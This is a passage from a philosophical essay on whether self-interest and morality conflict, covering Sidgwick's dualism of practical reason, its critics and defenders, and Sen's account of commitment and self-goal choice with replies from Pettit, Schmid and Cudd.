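Sen agrees with Kantians that rationality involves more than taking effective means to one's ends. In the introduction to *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), he imagines a person who sets out to cut off his toes with a blunt knife. A sharp one would make him more efficient, but hardly more rational. As Pauer-Studer quotes him, "Rationality cannot be just an instrumental requirement" for pursuing unexamined goals. Sen thinks a rational person subjects her goals and values to reasoned scrutiny, and that moral considerations belong in that scrutiny.

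Parfit has a similar example, in which a man cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Both examples make it plausible that we can criticize an aim itself as irrational, which economists don't try to do when they take preferences as given. But both men harm only themselves, and an egoist can agree that they are irrational. To criticize the egoist in the same way, we would need a reason to think that indifference to other people is a similar mistake.

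Sen does not try to prove that immoral action is always contrary to reason. He treats Kant's universal law as one method of establishing moral objectivity, and he complains that economists have left such reasons out. But Pauer-Studer finds that he does not equate the rules of rationality with the rules of morality, and places him between Hume and Kant. Anderson has urged Sen to adopt her more fully Kantian theory. Pauer-Studer thinks Sen is right not to, since a person need not first identify with a group to act on a principle that everyone could accept; she can act on it because she sees that it is right.

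Sen's position explains how committed people can be rational without implying that everyone who lacks their commitments is irrational. Suppose a factory owner learns that her waste is making people ill downstream. If she has never asked whether her profits justify this, Sen can criticize her for failing to examine her aims. If she thinks about it carefully, admits the harm and keeps dumping the waste, he can still say that she is acting wrongly and has good reasons to stop, but his account of scrutiny does not show that she must find those reasons decisive.

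## The view that self-interest and morality really conflict

Henry Sidgwick, whose ethics Edgeworth followed, took a bleaker view than Sen of cases like the factory owner's, because he thought reason supports both self-interest and morality. In an 1870 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he complained that self-love and conscience both claim to rule us and "neither will yield to the other".

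Suppose Irene, a concert violinist, is driving alone at night when she finds two strangers trapped in a burning car. She can pull them both out, but she will burn her hands so badly that she can never play again. If she drives on, the strangers will die and nobody will know she was there. She would feel guilty for years, but her life would still go better than if she lost her music.

### Sidgwick's two principles

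In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick looked for self-evident principles, which a person can see are true by reflecting on them, without deriving them from anything else. He thought that prudence and benevolence pass this test but most moral rules fail it. For example, "I ought to keep my promises" may be true, but it seemed to him to need further justification.

Sidgwick's principle of prudence lets us prefer a pleasure today to a greater one next year because next year's is less certain, but not merely because today's comes sooner. He reached his principle of benevolence by similar reasoning. The good of a whole life is made up of the good at each of its moments, and universal good is made up of the good of every individual. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, just as a moment matters no more because it is the present one. Sidgwick concluded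 that he ought not to prefer his own lesser good to the greater good of another. He found this as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

Prudence, stated this way, doesn't conflict with benevolence. Irene can care as much about her old age as about tonight and still give up her career for the strangers. Skorupski (2001) points out in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that most of Sidgwick's statements of the egoist's principle only rule out preferring the present to the future. A conflict requires a further claim, which Sidgwick made in an 1889 essay. He said it would be irrational to sacrifice any of his own happiness unless an equal gain in it made up for the loss at some time.

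Sidgwick thought this conviction was as clear and certain as its rival, and that common sense accepted both. But the appeal to common sense is weak. Most people who heard that Irene had saved the strangers would admire her, and few would think her irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Shaver thinks Sidgwick never made a compelling case for the egoistic side.

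Sidgwick thought that people who cannot take an interest in others' pleasures and pains miss a great deal of happiness, and that no form of imprudence is more flagrant. He was therefore not defending selfishness in the ordinary sense. Prudence recommends friendship, generosity and most of ordinary morality, and the two principles conflict only in rarer cases such as Irene's.

### Why only a moral order could make them agree

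Institutions can bring duty and self-interest closer together. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, used "sanctions" to mean the pains and pleasures that motivate people to follow a rule. Harrison (2001), in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, explains that Bentham generally took people to be self-interested and asked what a legislator could do with them. If theft leads to prison, even a selfish man has a reason not to steal. Sidgwick added the pleasure of acting well and the pain of remorse to these sanctions. But in Irene's case, no witness will report her, and remorse will hurt her less than losing her career would.

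Becoming a utilitarian would not bring a person's interests and duty closer together. Sidgwick admitted that utilitarianism demands more sacrifice than ordinary morality. He added that when a utilitarian thinks she should break a commonly accepted rule, social pressure works against her duty.

Self-interest and morality can agree in every case only if something makes up for every sacrifice. A just God who rewarded people for promoting the general happiness would make the rescue the best thing Irene could do for herself. So would an impersonal moral order in which virtue is always rewarded in the end. But when Sidgwick examined his moral convictions, he found no intuition that such an order exists. He wanted it to exist, but he knew that people's desires are often disappointed.

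He considered accepting a moral order as an assumption that reason needs in order to be consistent. He thought this would be harder to reject if natural science also depends on assumptions that we accept only because our beliefs would not fit together without them, but he left that question to general philosophy. He also looked for evidence that people survive death, and in 1882 he helped found the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated telepathy, mediums and apparitions. By the end of his life he thought the work had been largely a waste of time. Even proof of survival would not have been enough, since Irene could live on after death without being compensated for her loss.

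The first edition of *Methods of Ethics*, published in 1874, says that without such an order the "Cosmos of Duty" is reduced to a chaos, and the book ends with the word "failure". Sidgwick removed this ending three years later but kept the conclusion. He did not think people should abandon morality. Reason would still support duty wherever duty agreed with self-interest, and sympathy and upbringing would still make people want others to follow moral rules. But where a person recognized a conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side". Irene would then follow her strongest impulse, and neither choice would be more rational than the other.

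This result is surprising because strong reasons on both sides do not usually cancel each other out. Someone with excellent reasons to take either of two jobs still has those reasons while she decides. Sidgwick's conclusion makes sense only if each principle is supposed to settle the matter by itself, and his readers disagree about whether he meant that.

### A contradiction, or two separate theories

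Frankena (1974), in *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, argues that Sidgwick partly misdescribed his problem as one about duty and interest. On Frankena's reading, Sidgwick faced a possible conflict between two ethical principles that he took to be self-evident and absolute. If they conflict, Irene both ought and ought not to save the strangers. But Sidgwick held that self-evident propositions must be consistent, so at least one of the principles would have to be false or not absolute.

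J. L. Mackie, quoted in Dobrijević's *The Dualism of Practical Reason and the Autonomy* (2016), replied that the two principles do not contradict each other by themselves. They conflict only given that what is best for one person is not always best for everyone. This explains why Sidgwick thought God's existence would help, since a God who rewarded virtue would make what is best for each person also best for everyone.

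Skorupski shows that the exact wording matters. The first three rows below follow his discussion, and the last uses Sidgwick's principle of 1889.

| The two principles | If virtue always paid | In a world like ours |
|---|---|---|
| The strength of a reason always matches the general good; it always matches one's own good | Both can be true | They conflict |
| Only the general good gives reasons; only one's own good gives reasons | They contradict each other | They contradict each other |
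| The general good gives some reason; one's own good gives some reason | Both can be true | Both can be true |
| Aim at the general good; never accept a loss that nothing repays | A person can follow both | A person sometimes cannot follow both |

The first version fits what Sidgwick says about God, but it leaves out what gives people their reasons. The second includes this, but makes the principles impossible for even God to reconcile. The third doesn't need God, because Irene can have a reason on each side. Skorupski doubts that anyone can state Sidgwick's dualism coherently. The fourth version seems to avoid his objection, since it doesn't require the two principles to contradict each other about what gives people reasons. Irene could follow both principles in a world where she was compensated for what she gave up, but not in ours.

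David Brink reads Sidgwick differently, taking utilitarianism as his theory of what is morally right and egoism as his theory of what is rational. On this reading, Irene can be morally required to save the strangers and still have most reason to drive on. The two theories don't contradict each other, but a person can know her duty and have no good reason to do it.

Brink describes a possible view, but his reading does not fit Sidgwick's text well. Sidgwick said that he saw benevolence to be "reasonable" as well as "right", and that judging that one ought to do something gives a rational being some motive to do it. He therefore seems to have thought that reason requires benevolence too. Anyone who adopts the view Brink describes must also defend rational egoism against Parfit's earlier arguments.

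### Morality, etiquette and motives

Philippa Foot separated morality from reasons in another way in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). A rule of etiquette says that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who thinks etiquette is silly, but he may have no reason to follow it. Kant had thought that moral requirements give everyone reasons because they apply whatever a person wants. Foot answered that rules of etiquette apply in the same way, so something else would have to explain why moral rules give everyone reasons.

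She could not find that something else. Even if Irene cares nothing about strangers or about being a decent person, she acts wrongly by driving on. But Foot thought that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She did not think morality was as trivial as etiquette. Many people care deeply about justice and relieving suffering, and she compared them to volunteers in an army, who may fight as loyally as conscripts.

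The obvious objection is that moral requirements seem to bind us in a way that rules about invitations do not. Foot suggested that this feeling may come from how strictly we teach morality to children. Her suggestion explains the feeling but does not prove that morality's authority is an illusion, since parents might also teach important truths strictly. Foot later changed her mind, arguing in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that someone who ignores moral considerations is reasoning badly.

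In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires. Sound deliberation also corrects mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he wants to.

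Irene might picture the strangers' families and discover that she cares about them. But if no sound deliberation could lead her to care, Williams held that she has no reason to stop, though we can still call her selfish or cruel. He argued that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and a consideration that could never move Irene could not explain anything she does. Korsgaard replied that if a fully rational person would care about strangers, Williams's condition excuses nobody. Williams would then ask why someone who doesn't care must have made a mistake in deliberating.

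Sidgwick holds that being rational is enough to give Irene both a self-interested reason and a moral one. In 1972, Foot held that Irene's interests and desires give her reasons, but that morality does so only if she cares about what it protects. Williams applied his condition to self-interest as well. If a sick man does not care about his health, and no sound deliberation would make him care, he has no reason to take his medicine. So if Irene is wholly callous, self-interest and morality give her conflicting reasons according to Sidgwick, but not according to Foot or Williams.

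Most people in Irene's place would care about both the strangers and their own lives. According to all three philosophers, they would then have reasons on each side, and they would need some way to decide between them. The same problem arises in less dramatic cases. In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore imagines receiving a large raise. He seems to have most moral reason to give the money to effective charities and most self-interested reason to spend it on luxuries, so what he should do depends on how the two kinds of reason combine.

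### Whether evolution explains egoism away

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that Sidgwick could have settled his dualism in favor of benevolence. They draw on an old worry about evolution and ethics, which Charles Darwin illustrated by suggesting that if we lived as bees do, we would think mothers had a duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that such examples cast doubt on particular rules but not on the abstract principle that we should promote the good, since the best rules for bees might differ from the best rules for us.

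De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this reply against egoism. They trust an intuition most when it survives careful reflection, other careful thinkers share it, and people wouldn't hold it regardless of whether it was true. They think egoism fails the third condition. Ancestors who looked after themselves and their families left more descendants, so we would feel entitled to favor ourselves even if we weren't.

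Natural selection, however, would not have favored equal concern for distant strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think we recognize the truth of benevolence through a general ability to reason. This ability helped our ancestors survive, and it lets us do advanced mathematics, which did not help them. On this account, Irene's feeling that her own hands matter more than two strangers' lives is an inherited bias, and she has decisive reason to save the strangers.

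Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, answers that evolution would produce what he calls kin altruism, a special concern for one's own children and relatives, rather than egoism. People who cared only about their own well-being would have had little reason to go through childbirth and raise a family. If Irene's daughter were in the burning car, we would expect an evolved mother to reach in, but an egoist would do so only if it was best for herself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that kin altruists behave much more like egoists than like impartial people. Crisp doubts this too, since a population of egoists would have fought one another and died out.

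Crisp adds that if egoism is only an extension of our evolved concern for ourselves, benevolence could equally be an extension of our evolved concern for others. Knowing where a belief came from also need not undermine it. He would go on believing that 7 + 5 = 12 even if someone proved to him that he believes it because his ancestors needed to share out food.

Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, similarly concludes that such arguments undermine either both principles or neither. Andes draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that moral judgments usually begin as emotional reactions and people find arguments for them afterwards. If Haidt is right, benevolence may have grown out of feelings such as pity.

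Andes thinks a different objection matters more, which is that these evolutionary arguments have no bearing on the dualism on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own view of reason. If reason can discover truths that did not help our ancestors survive, it could have discovered a principle of self-interest in the same way it could have discovered benevolence.

These replies seem right about the principles. Irene may still learn something from evolution about how far to trust her feelings, because her terror of the flames would be just as strong if saving the strangers were clearly right. But she should be equally careful with her pity, which would be stronger for a child she could see than for two adults behind smoke.

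### Two reasons that can outweigh each other

Crisp keeps both of Sidgwick's principles but treats neither as absolute. He holds that each of us has a reason to advance our own good and a reason to advance everyone's good, and that either can outweigh the other in a particular case. Crisp thinks Sidgwick overlooked this possibility partly because Sidgwick wanted precise principles and left little room for judgment about particular cases.

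Suppose losing her career would cost Irene 10 units of well-being, and the rescue would bring the two strangers a total of 80. If her own good counts w times as much as theirs when she decides, she has more reason to save them whenever w is less than 8 (since 80 must be greater than 10w). Crisp offers no such formula and would leave the weighing to her judgment, but the formula shows that she would be judging how much each side stands to gain or lose and how much more her own good counts.

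De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that any view of this kind undermines morality, because it allows that a person could act wrongly without being irrational. Crisp answers with a version in which benevolence takes priority over self-interest except when someone would have to make a huge sacrifice to bring trivial benefits to a great many people who are already much better off than she is. Most of the time, this version would require the same sacrifices from most of us as pure benevolence would. Irene would have to save the strangers, since saving their lives is not a trivial benefit. Crisp concedes that his view makes morality less important but denies that the view undermines it.

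Hills (2003), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, argues that adding a bias toward oneself to utilitarianism does not solve Sidgwick's problem. It may seem to someone at times that only her own life should count in her decision, and at other times that everyone's should count equally. Giving her own life extra weight captures neither thought, whatever the weight. A convinced egoist would also reject the weights, and Hills thinks that no moral theory, utilitarian or not, can be shown to be one that the egoist would be unreasonable to reject.

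Crisp can reply that the egoist may be mistaken even if nobody can prove it to her. This is a fair answer to the question of what reasons Irene has. But it concedes a good deal to Sidgwick, who wanted principles that any rational person would accept on reflection.

Skorupski thinks Irene's own good should get no extra weight when she knows what would be best overall. He describes a soldier, Fred, who is defending a position with his comrades against an evil enemy when a grenade lands among them. Fred has the best chance of surviving if he runs, and the next best if he drops to the ground. If he throws himself on the grenade, he will die but save the most lives. In Skorupski's view, Fred is morally obliged not to run, but he is not obliged to fall on the grenade. He falls on it anyway, because he thinks he has most reason to do so.

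If Fred's own life had enough extra weight, he would have been wrong about this and his heroism would have rested on a mistake, which Skorupski finds hard to believe. On his view, Irene has most reason to save the strangers even though driving on would not be wrong. But if Skorupski is wrong, Fred need not have been mistaken about much, because his sacrifice could have been fully rational without being the only rational choice.

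Dobrijević prefers an answer he finds in Kant, that happiness has value only when a person gets it by permissible means. On this view, if driving on is wrong, Irene's career gives her no reason to do it. This would remove the conflict, but it is hard to accept that her years of music would have no value, since she would enjoy them just as much as a violinist who had never found the car.

### Rough comparisons

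Parfit came to think that in cases like Fred's and Irene's, either choice can be rational. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) holds, against Sidgwick, that there are truths about how strong self-interested reasons are compared with impartial ones, though these truths are imprecise. Many self-interested reasons are clearly too weak to outweigh the impartial reasons against them. But when one act would be better for everyone taken together and another would be better for us or for people close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either.

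In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) explains that two things that differ in quality may be only imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is better than the other but they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one may then not make it the better of the two, as it would if they were exactly equal.

Parfit gives no numbers, but suppose that Irene could reasonably count her own good anywhere from 1 to 15 times as much as a stranger's. Her loss of 10 units would then count as anything from 10 to 150, against the strangers' 80, so she has sufficient reason to save them and also sufficient reason to drive on. If the rescue would also save a dog, raising the benefit to 85, she could still reasonably do either. But if she would suffer only a blister, a loss of 1 unit, it would count as at most 15, far less than the strangers' lives, and driving on would be irrational.

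Parfit accepts that, on his view, Irene could act wrongly without acting irrationally if morality requires the rescue. He also thinks that if the right act does not always have the best results, we may sometimes have sufficient or even decisive impartial reasons to act wrongly, for example when killing one innocent person would save several others.

*Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* argues that this last possibility threatens the importance Parfit gives to morality. If we sometimes have decisive reason to act wrongly, then a person considering an act should ask whether she has sufficient reason to do it, not whether it is wrong. The objection is weaker in Irene's case because Parfit does not say that she has decisive reason to drive on, and the wrongness of driving on might be one of the reasons she has to weigh.

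Parfit called Sidgwick's gloomy remarks about reason overstatements. His own view does limit Sidgwick's problem to fewer cases, since it implies that leaving two people to die to avoid a blister is contrary to reason. But it doesn't solve the problem in cases where either choice is rational. There, Irene has no more guidance than Sidgwick gave her, and her choice may again depend on whether pity or fear is stronger.

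### Skepticism about an overall "ought"

De Lazari-Radek, Singer, Crisp and Parfit all assume that we can ask what Irene ought to do, given both morality and her interests. Some philosophers think this question has no answer. They accept that she morally ought to save the strangers and that, for her own sake, she ought to drive on. But they deny that a further "ought" ranks one of these above the other.

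In "The Ring of Gyges" (1997), David Copp argued that when morality and self-interest conflict, neither outranks the other overall. Morality outranks self-interest by moral standards but not by the standard of self-interest, so neither standard can settle the matter. We might appeal to a third standard, Reason, but then we need to know why it has authority over the other two. If it has authority only by its own standard, we have the same problem we had with morality. If it has authority by a fourth standard, we have to ask what gives that standard its authority.

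Evan Tiffany defended a similar view in 2007, and Derek Baker argued in "Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter" (2018) against believing in an "ought" that belongs to no particular standard. *Non-conceptual normative pluralism and the dualism of practical reason* classes Tiffany and Baker as unrestricted pluralists and Copp as a restricted one. Unrestricted pluralists accept that any set of standards, including the code of medieval chivalry, generates its own "ought", while restricted pluralists accept only some standards as genuine sources of reasons.

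The same article examines a related view of Mathea Sagdahl's, which draws on Sidgwick. Sagdahl thinks that moral and prudential reasons are both genuine but cannot be compared. Parfit allows a rough comparison, so he can conclude that both of Irene's choices are rational. If her reasons cannot be compared at all, even that conclusion is unavailable. Sagdahl also differs from Sidgwick, who expected a single faculty of reason to settle such conflicts and regarded its inability to do so as a failure.

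Extreme cases make the skeptics' view harder to accept. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that we seem able to compare a very important consideration of one kind with a trivial one of another. If Irene could save both strangers by getting mud on her shoes, nearly everyone would say she ought to do it, without adding "morally speaking". A skeptic can answer that most of us care much more about morality than about clean shoes, and that we mistake the strength of our concern for a fact about what she ought to do overall. This may explain our confidence, but it also means that someone who let the strangers die to keep their shoes clean would have made no mistake overall.

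Copp's argument also assumes that an overall "ought" would have to come from one more standard. His critics can reply that the overall "ought" is what Irene is asking about when she stops beside the car and wonders what to do. She already knows what morality requires and what would be best for her, and she is still deciding. But having to decide does not prove that one answer is correct, since a shopper choosing between two identical tins also has to decide.

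If the skeptics are right, neither morality nor self-interest has authority over the other. Nobody can then claim that Gyges ought, all things considered, to leave the king alone, or that he ought to take the throne. Onlookers who call the honest man "a most wretched idiot" are then judging him only by the standard of self-interest.

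## Whether a person can act on goals that are not her own

Most philosophers would say that Irene wanted to save the strangers if she pulls them out, and that she wanted to keep her music if she drives on. Either way, she acts on a goal of her own. Sen came to think that this is not true of everyone, and in "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (1985) he argued that a committed person can choose an act that does not serve her own goals, even the unselfish ones. Even readers who agree with most of "Rational Fools" have found this hard to accept.

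### Three assumptions about self-interest

In that essay, Sen separated three assumptions that economists often treat as one. The philosopher Ann Cudd sets them out in *Commitment as Motivation* (2014). The first, self-centered welfare, is that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. The second, self-welfare goal, is that her only goal is to maximize her own expected welfare. The third, self-goal choice, is that she chooses only in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

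A father who is miserable when his daughter is ill does not fit the first assumption, because his welfare depends on hers. He may still fit the other two. If he pays for her treatment only to relieve his own distress, he is pursuing his own welfare. Sen had called this sympathy.

A woman who gives up a comfortable life to fight for her country's independence does not fit the second assumption. She expects to be worse off, so her conduct is commitment as Sen first described it. But independence is her own goal, and she does everything in pursuit of it, so she still fits the third assumption.

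Sen's example of someone who does not fit the third comes from *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A passenger is enjoying the sun in a window seat when the man beside her asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game better. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, and she would gladly lend him her newspaper. She pulls down the shade anyway. She wants to sit in the sun and wants people to be better informed, and neither goal is a reason to lower the shade. In Sen's view, she keeps both goals but does not pursue them because she wants to be fair to him.

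Each of the three assumptions can hold or fail separately, which gives eight combinations. *Exploring Sen on self-interest and commitment* (2024) illustrates them with a dilemma about internet dating. In one of the stranger combinations, a person's only goal is her own welfare, but her good manners sometimes stop her from pursuing it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why Sen needed the third assumption to fail. Unselfish goals don't remove the dilemma, since the two doctors who compete for a scarce drug still face it. If the payoffs include everything the doctors want and they cooperate anyway, they are not choosing by their own goals. Sen described such players as having the goals of the prisoner's dilemma but acting "as if" they ranked mutual cooperation first. Peacock notes that this closely resembles Sen's earlier language about acting on another preference ranking. Binmore would deny that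 such players exist.

### Pettit's objection

Pettit (2005), in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, asks how Sen could reject the belief-desire model of action. On this model, a person acts intentionally when she has a goal and believes her act will help achieve it. For example, a woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. If we deny that she had any goal, we can no longer explain why she opened it.

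The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid, who defends Sen, states the objection most clearly in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice* (2009). He takes a person's goal to be whatever has to happen for her to have done what she intended. Suppose I intend to close a door and a draft closes it first. I may be glad it is closed, but I have not done what I intended. I can also intend to get you to close the door, but I cannot intend your closing it, because only you can do that. Schmid compares acting on another person's goal to dying another person's death, which nobody can do, even by dying for that person. So even an assistant who lives to carry out her employer's wishes has to make those wishes her own goals before she can act on them.

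Pettit, as Cudd explains, distinguishes two kinds of commitment. A goal-modifying commitment changes the agent's own goals in response to other people's. A goal-displacing commitment leaves her goals as they are, but something else determines her choice, such as another person's goal, a group's goal or an impartial moral norm. If Maya's commitment is goal-modifying, the man's request gives her a new goal, to let him see his screen, and she cares about it more than about the sun. If it is goal-displacing, she lowers the shade without acquiring that goal.

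Only goal-displacing commitment conflicts with self-goal choice, and Cudd presents a dilemma for this kind of commitment. If the commitment moves Maya from outside her own goals, she seems to lower the shade like a robot rather than an agent, but if it moves her through her own goals, it has not displaced them.

Pettit considers three explanations of why Sen nevertheless wants the second kind. He favors the explanation that Sen has too narrow an idea of the goals a belief-desire agent can act on. According to Pettit, Sen assumes that such an agent can reason only from standing goals that form an integrated system. Maya's standing goals might include her health, her career and a better-informed public. If she could act only on these, her courtesy would have to come from outside her goals. But people also form goals on the spot. Pettit thinks that in what Sen calls commitment, a person forms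 a new goal that puts another person's good first, perhaps on one occasion only.

This diagnosis explains why the example seems convincing. Maya had no wish to help anyone play computer games before the man spoke, and she may have none after the plane lands. Pettit's description needs a small change, because Maya doesn't think the game is good for the man. Her new goal could be to grant a reasonable request.

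Pettit gave this argument at a workshop in St. Gallen in 2004, where Hausman and Schmid also discussed Sen's work. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, report that Pettit and Hausman agree that economists have neglected commitment, but hold that rational choice theory has room for it. For Hausman, commitments help shape a person's overall ranking. Pettit distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a phenomenal desire is one that a person feels, such as a craving for coffee. Maya feels no such desire to sit in the shade, but in the wider sense she wants to lower the window shade, since she is set on doing so.

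### Following a rule without sharing a goal

Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider one another's goals, so they can follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. In *Rationality and Commitment* (2007), thirteen philosophers and economists discuss his claims, and Sen replies to his critics in the closing essay. He drew on that reply when he wrote about the window shade.

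Sen answers that Maya can stop pursuing her own goals single-mindedly without taking up the man's. She follows a norm of good behavior that she approves of, which is to let others do what they really want. Sen calls this a self-imposed restraint. Maya would gladly deny that the man's goal had become hers.

Respecting someone's goal differs in practice from sharing it. If Maya wanted the man to succeed at his game, she would have some reason to lend him her charger when his battery ran low. The norm requires only that she not use her control of the shade to get in his way. Sen has in mind only goals that are not evil, so Maya could follow the norm and still refuse to darken the row for a man who wanted to go through another passenger's bag.

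However, this reply does not fully meet Pettit's objection. Pettit can say that Maya wants to behave considerately, and that this is now one of her own goals, even if she doesn't want the man to play. Sen can answer that she is not trying to achieve considerate behavior in the way she might try to get a tan. A chess player tries to win while keeping to the rules, and she does not normally treat keeping to them as a second aim to weigh against winning. But if her opponent leaves the room and she is tempted to move a piece, she may well have to weigh the two, and then keeping to the rules looks more like a goal.

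An economist can represent Maya's conduct, like that of Becker's honest people, either as a limit on her options or as a preference, and both models predict that she will lower the shade. Sen accepts that "as if" preferences work well enough as a formal device. But Schmid quotes Sen's remark about Japanese employees who worked themselves to death, that "the sociology of the phenomenon" calls for more than a formal equivalence. A model that correctly predicts how long these employees worked may still misrepresent their reasons.

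Sen's claim also varies in strength with his wording. In 1985 he defined self-goal choice as the assumption that each act is guided "immediately" by the pursuit of one's own goals. In a later version, a person's choices must be based "entirely" on that pursuit. McClennen's resolute farmer, whose own corn is safely in, helps with his neighbor's because he agreed to. This work brings in none of his own corn, so the agreement guides him more immediately than any goal of his own, and he does not fit the 1985 version. He may fit the later one, because he made the agreement for the sake of his own harvest. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to act without any basis in one's own goals could still accept that people often follow rules that serve their goals indirectly.

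### Goals that belong to a group

Schmid agrees with Pettit that nobody can act on another individual's goal without adopting it, but thinks Sen was right about goals that people share. Sen wrote that a "sense of identity" with a group partly disconnects a person's choices from her own goals. Schmid warns against taking this to mean that she identifies with another person. The harder she tried to become that person, the clearer it would be that she was the one trying. When she identifies with a group, she can remain herself while thinking of herself as one of "us".

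When two pianists play a duet, each aims to play her part as her share of what they are doing together. Two strangers who happened to be practicing the same parts in neighboring rooms would each aim only to play her own. Schmid concludes that we cannot correctly describe the goal of either duet partner without mentioning the goal they share.

Schmid does not treat the pair of pianists as a third musician. The two individuals do all the acting, and each has a goal of her own, which is to contribute. He argues that some of people's own goals depend on shared ones, which a theorist who thinks all goals are private will miss, but he does not claim that people who act together violate self-goal choice. His argument is a real criticism of economic models, but it is weaker than Sen's claim, because each pianist still acts on a goal she has.

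Another of Schmid's examples seems to go further. Some passers-by are pushing a car together when one of them suddenly feels estranged from what she is doing. She no longer aims to contribute, though she still thinks of moving the car as "our" goal. Schmid infers that a shared goal is not just a set of individual goals, and that it gives her a standard by which she is now failing to do her part. This is plausible, but Sen needs an example of a person who acts without a goal of her own. If this passer-by no longer aims to contribute, she will presumably stop pushing, so she has a shared goal that she does not act on.

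Schmid also thinks shared goals can explain how commitments motivate people. The philosopher John Searle holds that someone who has ordered a beer has a reason to pay for it, whether or not she wants to. Searle says that recognizing this reason creates a new desire, which moves her to pay. Schmid finds such desires "simply too good to be true", since people often recognize a reason and do nothing about it. He thinks a desire that "we" have avoids this difficulty. It can move a member of the group, and because it is not hers alone, she can also use it to criticize what she wants for herself.

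This account fits strikers, musicians and prisoners who reason as a team, but not Maya, who has no joint project with the man beside her. If we counted a tolerable flight as a goal that all passengers share, almost any two people who meet would share some goal, and the idea of a shared goal would explain little. Pauer-Studer thinks Sen's criticism of economics needs only a person who can reflect on and critically assess her aims, which Maya can do without belonging to a team.

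### Commitments that people do not notice

Cudd looks for goal-displacing commitment in conduct that people do not think about. She first sets aside commitments that fit the standard theory and do not conflict with self-goal choice. A trader may keep her promises to build a reputation, and a smoker may throw away a full pack to control himself. People also adopt norms and moral causes as their own goals.

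Other commitments are tacit, meaning that people follow them without being aware of it. People in Kansas wear formal suits in summer, when it is humid and 100°F (38°C). Children learn how far to stand from a stranger and keep that distance as adults. Cudd also imagines Anil, who picks a mango. He may pick it to impress his girlfriend with his commitment to authentic Indian cooking, in which case he acts on his own goal. Or he may pick it because he always cooks the food of his homeland and has never asked why. Cudd counts both as agency because she thinks being an agent means responding to norms, consciously or not.

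An economist can model the second Anil as if he were maximizing the authenticity of his dinners. Cudd thinks it would be unrealistic to call this his goal, because he doesn't acknowledge it. If he noticed the habit and embraced it, authenticity would become one of his goals and the standard theory would apply, but he might instead decide to cook something else.

Cudd describes much of everyday conduct well, but Pettit's defenders can reply that a goal does not have to be conscious. A typist has the goal of hitting the right keys, though she rarely thinks about them. Cudd herself accepts that habits can serve a person's own goals without the person's awareness. So Anil may want to cook with mango, and the norm may explain why he wants to.

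Tacit commitments are also very different from what Sen was defending. Maya hears a request, thinks about it and decides, and Sen holds that her decision can survive her own critical scrutiny. Cudd's examples of tacit commitments include racial prejudice that communities instill in their members, and oppressed people's sense that their inferior position is inescapable. She says the agent need not have a rational motive in such cases, as long as an observer could make sense of the conduct. People may well depart from their own goals in this way, but this doesn't support Sen's view that doing so can be reasonable.

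Cudd offers a different defense for the prisoner's dilemma, that acting on the group's preferences is rational because it helps a player satisfy her own. But Macintosh's objection to Sen's earlier proposal, that each player still does better by defecting, applies here too. And if Tanya cooperates in order to better satisfy her own preferences, she is still pursuing her own goals.

### How much of the dispute is about words

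Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "goal". In the broad sense, which Pettit's argument relies on, a person's goal is whatever she intends to do. Maya intends to lower the shade, so lowering it is her goal. Self-goal choice is then true of every intentional act, and we learn nothing from it about how people behave. In the narrow sense, which Sen's example relies on, a person's goals are the things she would like to see happen. Maya would like the sun to shine on her and the man to read a newspaper, but she lowers the shade out of courtesy. Self-goal choice is then a substantial claim about people, and her act is evidence against it.

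*Exploring Sen on self-interest and commitment* defends Sen against critics who, it argues, rely on strained definitions of "interests" and "goals". Its example is a British member of Parliament who feels conflicting duties over Brexit. She wants Britain to stay in the European Union, but votes to leave because her constituents chose to. It would be misleading to say that leaving was her goal, since she would be delighted to lose the vote. Pettit could say, more accurately, that her goal was to represent her constituents, but this resembles the "definitional egoism" that Sen complained of. Pettit has a better excuse than the economists did, because he needs some goal to explain her vote and does not suggest that she was selfish.

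Some of the disagreement is substantive, because a rule and a goal can require different acts. Suppose a member of Parliament could persuade two colleagues to follow their constituents' wishes by ignoring her own constituents once. If her goal is for members to represent the people who elected them, she should make the trade, but if she follows the rule "represent your constituents", she should refuse. Pettit can give her a more specific goal, such as representing her own constituents in today's vote, which would also lead her to refuse. But we could identify that goal only by looking at the rule. Pettit seems right that she must intend what she does, but Sen also seems right that her intention can come from a rule rather than from any result she hopes for.

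### What Sen's case against economics would lose

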